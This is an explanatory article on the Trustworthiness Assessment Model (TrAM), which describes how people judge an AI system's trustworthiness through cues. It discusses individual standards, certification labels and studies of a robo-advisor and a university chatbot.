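# The Trustworthiness Assessment Model (TrAM): how people judge whether an AI system deserves trust

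## What problem does the model address, and where does it come from?

The Trustworthiness Assessment Model (TrAM) is a psychological theory of how people judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system deserves their trust. Nadine Schlicker, Kevin Baum, Alarith Uhde, Sarah Sterz, Martin Hirsch and Markus Langer, who work at universities and a research centre in Germany and Japan, published it in full in 2025. They use "AI system" to mean any technology that automates a decision wholly or in part, including robots and machine-learning models.

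The theory starts from two opposite mistakes. People may overrate a poor system, stop watching it closely and let its errors through, or they may underrate a good system and discard correct output. Automation researchers call the first behaviour misuse and the second disuse, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) traces both terms through the literature. Experiments have found both mistakes. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), the article by Schlicker, Baum and colleagues that sets out the model, cites research on automation bias, the tendency to overestimate at first how far a system deserves trust for certain tasks, and on algorithm aversion, in which people seem to underestimate a system once they have seen it fail.

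People disagree even about properties that seem objective, such as a system's accuracy. Developers therefore cannot assume that users will notice when a system improves, and a system that has become worse may keep its good reputation.

Older theories of trust start from a person's existing opinion of the other party and describe how it leads to trust, and then to action. They don't address how the person formed that opinion or whether it was right. The TrAM tries to address both.

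### The vocabulary of trust

Trust involves a trustor, who gives or withholds trust, and a trustee, the party that may receive it. The trustee can be a colleague or a company, but in the TrAM it is an AI system.

Trustors differ in their propensity to trust, a general readiness to trust others that they have before they meet any particular trustee. It matters most when the trustor knows little about the other party. This propensity develops over a lifetime and then stays fairly stable, so a designer or trainer can do little to change it. Automation researchers describe a similar disposition toward machines, though one cannot simply infer it from how readily someone trusts people.

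Schlicker and colleagues adopt the 1995 definition of trust by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. Under this definition, trust requires risk and vulnerability. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that two parties can cooperate without trust if neither is vulnerable, and that Mayer and his co-authors speak of confidence instead of trust when there is no risk.

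Trusting behaviour is acting on trust, for example by following a system's recommendation. Someone who trusts a system may still do the job by hand when a mistake would be serious, while someone who is short of time or goes along with colleagues may accept its output without much trust in it. Behaviour also depends on people's confidence in their own skill. Visser and colleagues report a 1994 finding by Lee and Moray that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Recording only whether people follow a system's advice therefore doesn't show how much they trust it.

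The word "trustworthiness" causes the most trouble, because some authors use it to mean a property of the trustee and others use it to mean the trustor's opinion of the trustee. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish actual trustworthiness, which is how far a system's characteristics meet a particular trustor's requirements, from perceived trustworthiness, which is how far the trustor thinks they do.

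### Two models that begin with an opinion

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman set out their definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, which became a standard starting point for research on trust in automation and AI. In their model a trustor weighs three qualities of the trustee:

- ability, the skills that let the trustee get something done in a particular domain;
- benevolence, goodwill toward the trustor that goes beyond the trustee's own profit;
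- integrity, adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable.

Trust is high when the trustor sees all three qualities as high, and a deficiency in any one of them can weaken it. The trustor's propensity to trust determines how strongly these impressions affect trust. Perceived risk then affects whether the trustor acts on that trust. This action is called "risk taking in a relationship" in the model, and Schlicker and colleagues rename it trusting behaviour. The three qualities influence trust but do not fully determine it, since some trustors withhold trust from a trustee who has all of them and others trust one who has little of any.

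In 2004 the engineering researchers John Lee and Katrina See adapted this scheme to machines in *Trust in Automation*. They defined trust slightly differently, as the attitude that an agent will help achieve the trustor's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They also replaced the three qualities with three "bases of trust". Performance, the counterpart of ability, is how competently the automation achieves its operator's goals. Purpose, the counterpart of benevolence, is whether the automation seems to be on the trustor's side. Process differs most from its counterpart, integrity, because it concerns whether the machine's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve what the operator wants, rather than the trustee's principles.

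These definitions mix the trustee's actual qualities with the trustor's perception of them. Mayer and his co-authors define ability as something the trustee has, but benevolence as the extent to which a trustee "is believed to want to do good", and integrity as "the trustor's perception" of the trustee's principles. Lee and See's definitions are mixed in the same way. Performance and process read as facts about the machine, while purpose "reflects the perception" of a favourable orientation. A model built on such definitions doesn't represent the trustee's actual qualities separately, so it can't compare them with the trustor's perception.

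Suppose two doctors are considering the same diagnostic program. One has used it for months, the other has seen only a certification label, and they form different opinions of its ability. The 1995 model can explain how either opinion leads to a decision. It doesn't explain why the opinions differ or which is more accurate, though how well the decision turns out depends heavily on that accuracy.

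Earlier work had partly filled this gap. Lee and See discussed the match between trust and a machine's real capabilities, which they called calibration. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* notes that they also modelled how context, the agent's characteristics and human cognition affect whether trust is appropriate. Later authors mostly cite them for their terms and overlook that model. Liao and Sundar (2022) came closer in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, which uses a model called MATCH to describe how AI systems communicate trustworthiness through cues and how people use those cues to form a judgement. They also define what makes a cue reliable. Schlicker and colleagues cite this work and grant that earlier researchers sometimes distinguished actual from perceived trustworthiness, but they maintain that no one had explicitly described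 the process linking the two and the factors that make it accurate. Given MATCH, that claim is somewhat too strong, at least about the process. The TrAM is more distinctive in adopting an existing theory of accurate judgement from another branch of psychology.

### How people judge people

Psychologists who study how people judge one another had long faced a similar problem. Personality and intelligence are latent, meaning that nobody can observe them directly or measure their true value. Societies still define such qualities, revise the definitions, and build tests and questionnaires that assess them more or less reliably. People also judge these qualities in everyday life, but with much less care.

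Schlicker and colleagues give the example of someone who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes and concludes that this person is an extravert. The observer hasn't seen the trait itself but has inferred it from two cues, the talking and the clothes. These cues are the only connection between the person's actual extraversion and the extraversion that the observer perceives.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described this arrangement in his lens model, for which the TrAM paper cites a 1956 work. In the model, an observer judges a hidden trait through a set of visible cues, which lie between the trait and the judgement like a lens. Each cue is connected to both the trait and the judgement, and the two connections can differ in strength. Extraverts may really talk more than other people, which would make talkativeness a good sign of extraversion, but an observer may give it a great deal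 of weight or hardly any. Judgement goes wrong when the weight an observer gives a cue doesn't match how well the cue indicates the trait. For example, if colourful clothes have little to do with extraversion, an observer who relies on them heavily will be confident and often mistaken.

David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, published in 1995, develops this idea into four stages that cues must pass for a judgement of a trait to be accurate.

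1. **Relevance.** The cue has to be a real indication of the trait.
2. **Availability.** The cue has to be there for the observer to perceive. An extravert in a silent reading room has no chance to be talkative.
3. **Detection.** The observer has to notice it. Someone absorbed in a phone may miss the whole conversation.
4. **Utilization.** The observer has to interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. Someone who takes the chatter for nerves has noticed the right thing and drawn the wrong conclusion.

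Failure at any one stage can make a judgement wrong, for example when the cues are irrelevant or the observer overlooks good ones. The stages also help to locate the fault, which is not always the observer's. Relevance and availability depend on the person being judged and the situation, while detection and utilization depend on the observer. A wrong judgement can also affect later decisions. A manager who underestimates an employee's abilities, for instance, may assign them the wrong tasks.

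Schlicker and colleagues replace the person being judged with an AI system. Actual trustworthiness takes the place of the hidden trait, perceived trustworthiness takes the place of the judgement, and the same four conditions determine how well the two agree. The analogy is reasonable because a user cannot inspect every case a system will ever face, just as an acquaintance cannot inspect a personality. It is weaker in one respect. Actual trustworthiness depends on the trustor's individual standards, meaning what that person requires of a system, whereas how extraverted someone is does not depend on who is judging. Two people who judge the same AI system may therefore be trying to assess different things.

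### From a five-page sketch to the full model

*Towards Warranted Trust* (Schlicker and Langer, 2021) set out the core idea four years before the full article. The five-page paper was presented in September 2021 at Mensch und Computer, a German conference on human-computer interaction. It already applied Brunswik's and Funder's work to AI, with cues linking actual and perceived trustworthiness, and it included the four conditions for accuracy. Its stated aim was "warranted trust", which would come from a closer match between perceived and actual trustworthiness.

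A longer version appeared in 2022 on PsyArXiv, a server where psychologists post papers before journals review them. Uhde, Baum and Hirsch had joined the two original authors. Other researchers cite this preprint under two titles, but both share an identifier and refer to the same work. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) lists it as a 60-page manuscript titled *A Micro and Macro Perspective on Trustworthiness*, while others cite it as *Calibrated trust as a result of accurate trustworthiness assessment*.

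The journal *Computers in Human Behavior* received the manuscript on 19 June 2023 and a revision in September 2024, and accepted the article on 14 April 2025. The article is 19 pages long, appears in volume 170, and adds Sterz to the preprint's five authors.

The 2021 paper, which sketches the model, describes a single user who judges a system from its cues. One of three additions in the full article is a second, "macro" level, where the judgments of designers, certification bodies, managers and other users become cues for the next person. This level appears to have been in place by 2022, because one of the preprint's titles includes the word "macro".

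The 2025 article also defines actual trustworthiness more exactly than the abstract of Schlicker and Langer's 2021 paper, which uses the term without mentioning any trustor's standards. The article treats facts about the system as system characteristics, which are the same whoever is judging, and defines actual trustworthiness as the fit between those facts and one trustor's standards. Visser and colleagues, drawing on a European expert group on AI, use the term more loosely to include a system's functions and capabilities, its developers' motives, the care that went into building and validating it, and the value that society attaches to these things. Their description allows a system to be trustworthy without reference to a particular trustor, while the article's definition does not.

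The article's third addition is a proposal for how perceived trustworthiness leads to trust and then to behaviour. The article also distances itself from "calibrated trust", a contested term for trust that matches what a system can do, although one of the preprint's titles had used the phrase.

Schlicker and colleagues describe their 2025 article as a conceptual paper, and it reports no data of its own. They support individual links in the model with findings from other people's studies, most of which addressed other questions. They conjecture that people probably combine many cues into a single judgement in a nonlinear way, and that one cue, or the order in which cues arrive, could change the result considerably. They describe which cues count for more as an empirical question.

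## How does a person get from the system to a judgement of it?

Schlicker and colleagues call the part of the TrAM that deals with one trustor the "micro level". It starts with the facts about a system and what that person requires of it.

### What the system is like and what the trustor wants

System characteristics are all the facts that anyone could in principle know about a system. They include how well it works on a particular data set, how its interface looks, which company built it and what data the developers used to train and test it. No one ever knows them all. A classifier's 95% accuracy on a set of images is a system characteristic, but whether 95% is good enough depends on the trustor's individual standards.

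Schlicker and colleagues describe these standards as a list of requirements that a system would have to meet to be perfectly trustworthy in the trustor's eyes. The list depends on the trustor's goals, culture and values, on the laws they work under, such as the European Union's data protection regulation, and on what they could do without the system. Suppose a novice and an expert both want help with a medical diagnosis, and each asks whether the system would do better than they would alone. The novice might accept an accuracy of, say, 85%, while the expert, who makes fewer mistakes unaided, might insist on 95%. Two sensible people can therefore read the same test result and disagree about the system.

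Standards can be so vague that people don't notice they disagree. In another of the paper's examples, Bob wants a system to be fair, and Alice wants it to treat everyone equally regardless of their individual attributes. Bob has never spelled out what he means by fair, but he tacitly thinks that people who contribute more should receive more. The two would probably say that they agree, and then disagree about a particular system. Standards also affect what evidence people look for. If Alice cares about privacy, she may read a service's terms and conditions for evidence about how it handles her data, while Bob accepts them without reading them.

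A person's standards for a system change over time. Someone who gets better at a task may start to expect more of the software. Someone who learns how researchers measure accuracy may replace "the system should be accurate" with a demand for high specificity, meaning that it should rarely raise a false alarm.

### Actual trustworthiness

A system's actual trustworthiness for a particular task at a particular time is the result an all-knowing assessor would reach by marking each requirement on the list as met or failed.

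Nobody can fully measure a system's actual trustworthiness. It has several facets, such as ability, benevolence and integrity, and these divide further. Accuracy, for example, is part of ability. Even accuracy is impossible to measure over every case, so developers publish figures from a sample, such as precision (the share of the system's alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it catches). In the TrAM, these figures are cues to accuracy.

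Two trustors can have identical standards and still face different levels of actual trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a program that classifies melanoma, a skin cancer, and two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, who both require 90% accuracy. The program is right on 95% of cases on light skin and 80% of cases on dark skin, so it meets only the first patient's standard. They explain this by saying that system characteristics may themselves differ with the trustor, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of those characteristics as facts that don't depend on the trustor. The example doesn't need that explanation, because both accuracy rates are facts about the program for everyone, and each patient's standard concerns the rate for their own skin.

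Actual trustworthiness can also fall even if neither the software nor the standards change. For example, a program that recognises viruses becomes less accurate as the viruses mutate.

### Cues and perceived trustworthiness

A cue is any piece of information that the trustor can use as evidence. It may be an accuracy figure in the manual, a single output, an explanation of a recommendation, the time the system takes to answer, a crash, a company logo or another person's opinion. A single cue may reveal very little, and some cues mislead. People look for cues deliberately but also pick them up without noticing.

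The trustor uses these cues to fill in the requirement list, and the resulting list is perceived trustworthiness. The trustor ticks a requirement that the system seems to meet, crosses out one that it seems to fail, and leaves the box empty when unsure. Most people finish with some empty boxes. Knowing nothing about how a system handles private data is different from concluding that it handles the data badly, but a single rating on a scale might not distinguish the two. Researchers cannot observe perceived trustworthiness directly either, so they ask people to report it or infer it from how people use the system.

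### Four conditions for an accurate assessment

Each of Funder's four conditions can fail in its own way when someone judges an AI system.

Information about performance on the task is usually a relevant cue, while the popularity of a brand is only weakly relevant. A human-like manner is a typical example of an irrelevant cue, because developers can give any system a friendly voice, whatever its abilities. Yet research cited in the TrAM paper suggests that human-likeness can increase trust. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which applies the TrAM to university chatbots, gives interface design as a similar case. Irrelevant cues distort people's judgement only when people use them, which they do not always do. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found no significant correlation between the chatbot's perceived human-likeness and overall trust in it.

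Even a performance figure may be less relevant than it looks. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, three large language models (LLMs, programs that generate text) from 2024, on medical scenarios. On their own, the models correctly identified medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. People randomly assigned to use the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used a source of their choice. The 94.9% figure is accurate but a poor guide for a layperson who wants to find out what is wrong. Cues can also lose relevance as the world changes, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving some of them, such as performance metrics, an expiry date.

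Availability fails if, for example, a developer withholds information about the quality of the training data, because even a careful user can't then take it into account. Developers can improve availability by publishing model cards, which describe a system's purpose, data and possible biases. In the TrAM's terms, research on explainable AI also tries to improve availability by providing relevant cues about how a system reaches its output, which is especially hard for deep neural networks. Other cues emerge only after long use, but a trainer can reveal them earlier by deliberately showing new users some of the system's errors.

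A trustor may find every available cue, interpret them properly and still misjudge the system, because none of the cues pointed to its weakness in that situation. Schlicker and colleagues call such an assessment justified but not accurate. They recommend making better cues available instead of blaming the trustor.

People can fail to detect a cue because it is hard to see, as in the paper's example where a description of the training data is behind a faint link. They can also miss cues because of time pressure, mood or limited attention. Researchers can use eye tracking or usability tests to find out which cues people see, and designers can then make the relevant ones more prominent.

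Utilization can fail because laypeople seem to give a few personal experiences with a system more weight than results from large-scale testing. Someone who has seen a chatbot answer three questions well may dismiss a test in which it failed on hundreds. People also give more weight to an error at the start of an interaction than to a later one, which researchers call the first-error effect. They seem better at recognising a system's failures when they can do the task well themselves. Training could also teach people what precision and recall mean, or which signs tend to accompany a failure.

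It is less clear which cues would help most in practice. MIT AgeLab's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* lists this as an open research question about medical AI.

### Warranted cues

In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar consider cues from the designer's side. They call a cue warranted if the technology's creator uses it truthfully, it reflects the real trustworthiness of the underlying model, and it leads the intended users to a well-calibrated judgement, one that matches the quality the cue is about. To test calibration, researchers would change the model's quality and see whether users' trust changes with it. Where that takes too many resources, Liao and Sundar suggest asking whether users are able and motivated to think the cue through or, if not, whether the cue avoids triggering an unfounded rule of thumb, such as the belief that a system that explains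 itself must be competent.

Liao and Sundar's relevance condition is close to the TrAM's, and their calibration condition covers much of what Schlicker and colleagues call utilization. Their truthfulness condition has no counterpart among the TrAM's four conditions. Under the TrAM, a vendor's invented accuracy figure would be a cue with little or no relevance. Liao and Sundar pay more attention to deception and want the industry to favour "expensive" cues, such as certification from an established review board, because the investment these require makes deception harder. Schlicker and colleagues treat availability and detection as separate conditions, which lets them explain why a good cue may have no effect on anyone.

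### A constructed example with ten standards

In a hypothetical case, a dermatologist is considering a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions, and she has ten equally weighted standards for it. After reading the manual and trying the program, she marks six standards as met and one as unmet, and leaves three blank. The table compares her marks with whether the program actually meets each standard.

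| Number of standards | Dermatologist's mark | Does the program meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Met | Yes |
| 1 | Met | No |
| 1 | Unmet | No |
| 1 | Unknown | Yes |
| 2 | Unknown | No |

The program meets six of the ten standards, and the dermatologist ticked six. The totals match because her one wrong tick offsets the one standard she could have ticked but left empty, so comparing only the totals would make her judgement look perfect. Box by box, her list matches the facts on six standards, contradicts them on one and leaves three open.

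Schlicker and colleagues consider an assessment less than fully accurate when the two lists differ, but they give no formula for accuracy. One could score the dermatologist six out of ten, or six out of seven if counting only the marks she made. Equal weights are also a simplification, because Schlicker and colleagues expect weights to vary from person to person.

Suppose she wrongly ticked the requirement that the program be right on at least 90% of melanoma cases on dark skin. The manual gave an overall accuracy of 95%, and she assumed it held for all her patients. If the manual left out the results for dark skin, availability failed, and the vendor should publish them. If the results were in an appendix she never opened, detection failed, and a better layout might have helped. If she read them but thought the difference was unimportant, utilization failed.

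### Can lower standards make a system more trustworthy?

Under this definition they can, as Schlicker and colleagues say. They think lowering a standard may even be useful when it was unrealistic, for example when someone expects a system to be nearly perfect.

The same rule means that a program can become more trustworthy for someone who drops a standard it fails. Suppose the dermatologist stops caring about dark skin and deletes that line from her list. The program now meets six of nine standards instead of six of ten, so its actual trustworthiness for her rises from 60% to 67%, although nobody has changed its code. Deleting the line also removes her only wrong tick, so every mark left on her list is correct, but her patients with dark skin are no safer.

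In the TrAM, though, individual standards are not arbitrary. People relate them to a common understanding of trustworthiness, which public debate helps to form, so their standards are expected to overlap even though each person combines and weights them differently. The definition also leaves room for other people to object. If a patient with dark skin still requires 90% accuracy, the program fails that requirement, whatever requirements the dermatologist has dropped.

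This only partly solves the problem. The paper has no data on how far people's standards overlap. A shared standard can also be too low, as it would be if a whole profession overlooked how programs perform on dark skin. The definition does not distinguish giving up an unrealistic demand from giving up a necessary one. That requires an argument from medicine, ethics or law about what people ought to demand, which the TrAM does not supply.

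Like Visser and colleagues, some other researchers leave the trustor's standards out of actual trustworthiness. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* describes it as "a property of the trustee", and *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* refers to a match with the system's actual capabilities and reliability. Defined this way, actual trustworthiness is easier to measure, but it is closer to what Schlicker and colleagues call system characteristics. A view similar to their relative one appears in work on medical AI. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (2025), Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues report that experts at a workshop described trustworthiness as a relational process rather than a feature of a tool, though the experts were thinking of institutions as well as individual users.

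### Interviews about a virtual doctor

Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues, in *Trustworthy enough?* (2025), used the TrAM to study how people judge a virtual doctor that runs on an LLM. They conducted 51 interviews with 65 participants about real-world interactions with the program. Participants' trust ranged from none to complete, and many said they would trust the virtual doctor only under certain conditions.

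The researchers attribute this range to several factors. Participants differed in their benchmarks for trustworthiness, their individual standards, how they weighed risks against benefits, and how they detected and used cues. They also differed in their naive theories, which are lay beliefs about how something works. Third-party involvement in developing and testing the system was another important influence on their assessments.

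These results fit the claim that people can judge the same kind of system very differently, but they are weaker support for the particular parts of the model. The researchers set out to elaborate the TrAM, so it is unsurprising that they found individual standards, cue detection and cue utilization. Benchmarks and naive theories are more informative findings because they are not part of the original model.

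Interviews can reveal what people think of a virtual doctor and what reasons they give, but not whether their judgements are right. To check that, researchers would need an independent measure of how well the program meets each participant's standards. People may also be unaware of some of the cues they used, a difficulty that Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge for the model in general.

An experiment with answers of known quality comes closer to measuring accuracy. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) reports one in which participants evaluated medical answers from doctors and from an LLM and could not tell the two apart. They rated high-accuracy AI answers best, so they noticed some of the difference in quality, but they rated low-accuracy AI answers about the same as those from doctors.

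## How do other people's verdicts and labels enter the judgement?

Most people know something about an AI system before they first use it, because a colleague has praised it, a manager has bought it or a testing agency has approved it. The TrAM describes this at its macro level, where each party judges the system by its own standards and passes cues on to others. Schlicker and colleagues call this process trustworthiness propagation.

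Primary cues come directly from the system, and secondary cues come from another party's assessment of it. The same number can be a primary cue for one person and a secondary cue for another. When developers measure their program's accuracy on test images, the result is a primary cue for them. If they send the figure to a certification body, it is a secondary cue for that body. The body can get a primary cue by running its own tests. The developers may also have measured precision and recall and chosen not to share them.

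### One program from designer to end user

The designers of the dermatologist's program for classifying skin lesions are the first to assess it. Schlicker and colleagues expect designers to want stable performance, robustness, properly labelled training data and a better score than the best existing system on a benchmark (a standard set of test cases). If the program falls short, they can change it. They then pass on documentation, accuracy figures, a summary of the data and a list of known limitations.

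In a high-risk field such as medicine, a certification body will probably have to approve an AI program before anyone can sell it. The body applies standards that experts and officials have negotiated nationally or internationally, so a European body might reject a program that an American one accepts. A European expert group, for example, named transparency, robustness, diversity, non-discrimination and fairness as standards. The certification body passes on its assessment as a report, a label or a disclaimer about risks.

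Next, a hospital's management decides whether to buy the program. It bases its standards on business goals, such as lower costs, fewer risks and satisfied employees. A chief executive's speech in favour of the program, or a senior manager's reluctance to introduce it, may influence how staff judge it.

The dermatologist, as the end user, may start with vague standards that become more specific as she works with the program. She can draw on all the earlier cues and also sees the program's output every day. She has to judge each output as well as the program as a whole. If the documentation gives an error rate of 5%, she must still decide whether the program is wrong about the photograph in front of her. She may get better at this with experience or become less attentive out of habit. She also gives cues to others through remarks to colleagues, online reviews and recommendations to management.

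Cues also go back to the designers. If she reports a bug, they may lower their opinion of the program and repair it. The repair changes the system characteristics that everyone else is trying to assess, so the certificate then refers to an older version.

### Borrowed expertise and its risks

Secondary cues save time and let users rely on other people's expertise, since few users could evaluate a system's technical documentation themselves. Researchers call this reliance "trust by proxy". However, users then have to judge the source of a cue as well as the system.

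Secondary cues can be deceptive. Schlicker and colleagues illustrate this with the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker installed software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during official tests. The case also shows that primary cues can mislead, because the testers measured the cars themselves and still missed the higher emissions on the road.

Other sources make honest mistakes, like a colleague who recommends a system after barely using it. A cue can also mislead by omission, as when a developer publishes a single performance figure for brevity or withholds details to protect privacy or intellectual property.

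The model also implies that secondary cues can look more independent than they are. Suppose the certification body relied on the designers' accuracy figure, the hospital relied on the certificate, and a colleague relied on the hospital's choice. The dermatologist then has three favourable opinions that all rest on one test. Schlicker and colleagues mention highly correlated cues only briefly, as a topic for experiments.

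### Whose standards are behind a label?

An honest and accurate verdict can still mislead someone with different standards. If Bob relies heavily on Alice's opinion and assumes she wants what he wants, he may wrongly conclude that a system is trustworthy for him.

Schlicker and colleagues connect this to alignment, the effort to make AI systems fit human goals and values. They argue that if Alice's and Bob's standards differ, the system fails to match at least one of them. This is true when the standards conflict, as Alice's and Bob's ideas of fairness do, but not whenever they differ. For example, if Alice requires 90% accuracy and Bob requires 95%, a program that reaches 97% satisfies both.

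The same problem arises with a "trustworthy AI" label. Readers may assume that the label reflects their own standards and not investigate further. Schlicker and colleagues point to similar misreadings of eco-labels, fair-trade labels and seals for online shops. They accept that labels can spare people a laborious assessment, but they want each label to come with a summary of the standards the issuing institution applied. They also hypothesize that people will judge systems more accurately when the providers of secondary cues disclose their standards.

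Some evidence suggests that people read more into a label than its issuer meant. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1999 study of a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but it raised consumers' expectations of the products. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgements of specific scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

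The evidence is mixed on whether labels raise trust. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 people and found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but were less able to address worries about how well a model performs. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

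*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024), an experiment with 203 German participants, also found that the issuer mattered most. A company's certification of its own system had a negligible effect. For high-risk uses, participants trusted a certificate for the application more than one for the development process or the company's management of AI. Both results fit the TrAM's claim that users also assess the providers of secondary cues.

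*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for stating a label's standards. In three experiments, a simple label increased trust in AI systems and the intention to use them, and a label that listed its principles had a stronger effect on perceived trustworthiness and intended use. But Schlicker and colleagues want the standards stated so that people can judge accurately, and a clear statement should sometimes lower trust, when readers see that the label leaves out something they care about. An increase in average trust doesn't show that readers compared the label's standards with their own.

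De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. The missing label had apparently become a cue, one that could mislead people about a good system whose maker had never applied for certification.

### The robo-advisor experiment

Tausch and colleagues used the TrAM to compare a certificate with a formal proof for robo-advisors, which are programs that choose investments for clients. Ordinary testing checks such a program on a limited number of cases. Formal verification translates the program and a desired property into logic, and a solver checks whether the property holds for every possible input. The solver could prove, for example, that the program never recommends a risky portfolio to a risk-averse client. If the property fails, the solver returns a counterexample.

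In December 2024 and January 2025 the researchers recruited participants in Germany online and kept 520 of them for the analysis. Participants imagined that they had inherited 100,000 euros and could hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. The rest would go into an account that lost value to inflation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers:

- a program called FinBot, with no information about quality assurance;
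- FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for car inspections;
- FinBot with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly;
- a certified human adviser called Holger Müller.

After a simulated consultation about their finances and preferences, participants saw a portfolio of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. They chose how much to invest and then rated the adviser.

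| Adviser | Participants | Mean trust (1 to 5) | Median investment | Mean investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | 129 | 3.16 | €50,000 | €51,673 |
| FinBot, certified | 130 | 3.06 | €50,000 | €54,454 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 133 | 3.04 | €65,000 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | €62,500 | €59,696 |

Tausch and colleagues predicted that trust in FinBot would be lowest with no assurance, higher with a certificate and highest with a proof. But trust and ratings of the program's dependability barely differed between the three versions, and the sums people invested did not differ significantly either. People invested somewhat more with the human adviser than with the programs.

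The investment figures give little support to the possibility, raised by Tausch and colleagues, that seals influence behaviour without people noticing. The mean investment in the verified program was only about 4,300 euros higher than in the program with no assurance, while individual investments varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 31,000 euros. The verified program's median of 65,000 euros looks impressive, but many participants chose round sums such as 50,000 or 80,000, so a few different choices could move the median a long way.

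The researchers then told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was much higher after a gain than after a loss, by 1.25 standard deviations, and dependability ratings averaged 4.91 and 3.42 on a seven-point scale. Participants had read that both market conditions and the adviser's strategy contributed to the result, so it wasn't unreasonable to change their minds a little. But one result in one market is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, and they seem to have given it far more weight than the certificate or the proof.

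The experiment does not show that assurance is useless as a cue. The money was imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose by ignoring the adviser's quality. The descriptions also warned the certificate group that certification did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, and the proof group that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. These warnings were accurate, but they may have cancelled some of the reassurance.

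Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether participants noticed or understood the cues. Their only attention check was a question about who had put together and managed the portfolio. In the TrAM's terms, either detection or utilization could have failed. However, participants with the verified program felt they had a clearer idea of how their adviser worked than those with no assurance did (3.30 against 2.95 on a five-point scale), so some of them had apparently noticed the description and still saw no reason to trust the program more.

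Participants may have been right to ignore the proof. Tausch and colleagues regard it as highly relevant to an adviser's quality, but in the TrAM its relevance depends on what the trustor requires. A proof that a program respects a client's attitude to risk matters a great deal to someone who fears unsuitable investments, but little to someone who mainly wants high returns. The researchers asked participants about their investment preferences but not about what would make an adviser trustworthy to them, so they can't tell whether participants neglected a good cue or sensibly ignored one that didn't address their standards.

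### A university's name on a chatbot

People may also treat a system's provider as a cue. When a university offers a chatbot under its own name, users may infer that someone there has checked it. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* examines such a case at a large German university, where 526 students and employees answered a survey between March and May 2025. The main comparison covers the 116 who regularly used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT.

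The university's chatbot and ChatGPT both ran on GPT-4o by default. The university had put its name and design on the interface but had not retrained the model. Yet the 116 people trusted the university's chatbot more, rating it 3.60 on average on a five-point scale, against 3.08 for ChatGPT. They also reported fewer privacy concerns and fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) with the university's chatbot. The results were similar among the 68 people who had never switched it to another model.

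The lower privacy concerns had some basis, because the university kept chats out of model training and allowed access only from its own network. The impression that its chatbot hallucinated less is harder to justify. On a test of 50 questions that invite common misconceptions, the university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. This gap is too small to show that the university's chatbot was worse, but it doesn't support the belief that it was better.

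The university's reputation is a plausible explanation for the trust gap between the two chatbots, but the survey supports it only weakly. If users transferred their trust in the university to its chatbot, the gap should have been largest among those who trusted the university most, but it wasn't. Those users trusted both chatbots more, which may reflect a general readiness to trust. The gap also disappeared in a comparison of people who used only one of the systems.

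The researchers did not test the mechanism experimentally. ChatGPT showed a warning about mistakes below the input box, while the university showed its warning only on the login page, so users may have been less alert to errors there. The two systems also offered different features, and people used ChatGPT more for private purposes. Every participant rated the university's chatbot first. Any of these differences could have affected the result, and the survey cannot separate them from the effect of the university's name.

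## What does the model say about trust, reliance and calibration?

After judging a system's trustworthiness, a person still has to decide whether to trust it and whether to act on its output. Schlicker and colleagues sketch how these steps might work, as a starting point for discussion rather than a complete theory.

### From perception to action

In the TrAM, a circle represents perceived trustworthiness. Before a person knows anything about a system, uncertainty fills the whole circle. As the person picks up cues, two other areas replace part of this uncertainty. The first is the perceived presence of trustworthiness, which grows clockwise from twelve o'clock and corresponds to the ticked boxes on the person's requirement list. Next to it is the perceived absence of trustworthiness, which corresponds to the crossed-out boxes.

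Trust arises when the presence area reaches the trust threshold, a point on the circle. People with a high propensity to trust have a lower threshold, so they need less evidence. The further the area extends past the threshold, the stronger the trust may be. Trusting behaviour has its own threshold, which rises when harm is more likely or more serious and falls when the expected benefits are larger.

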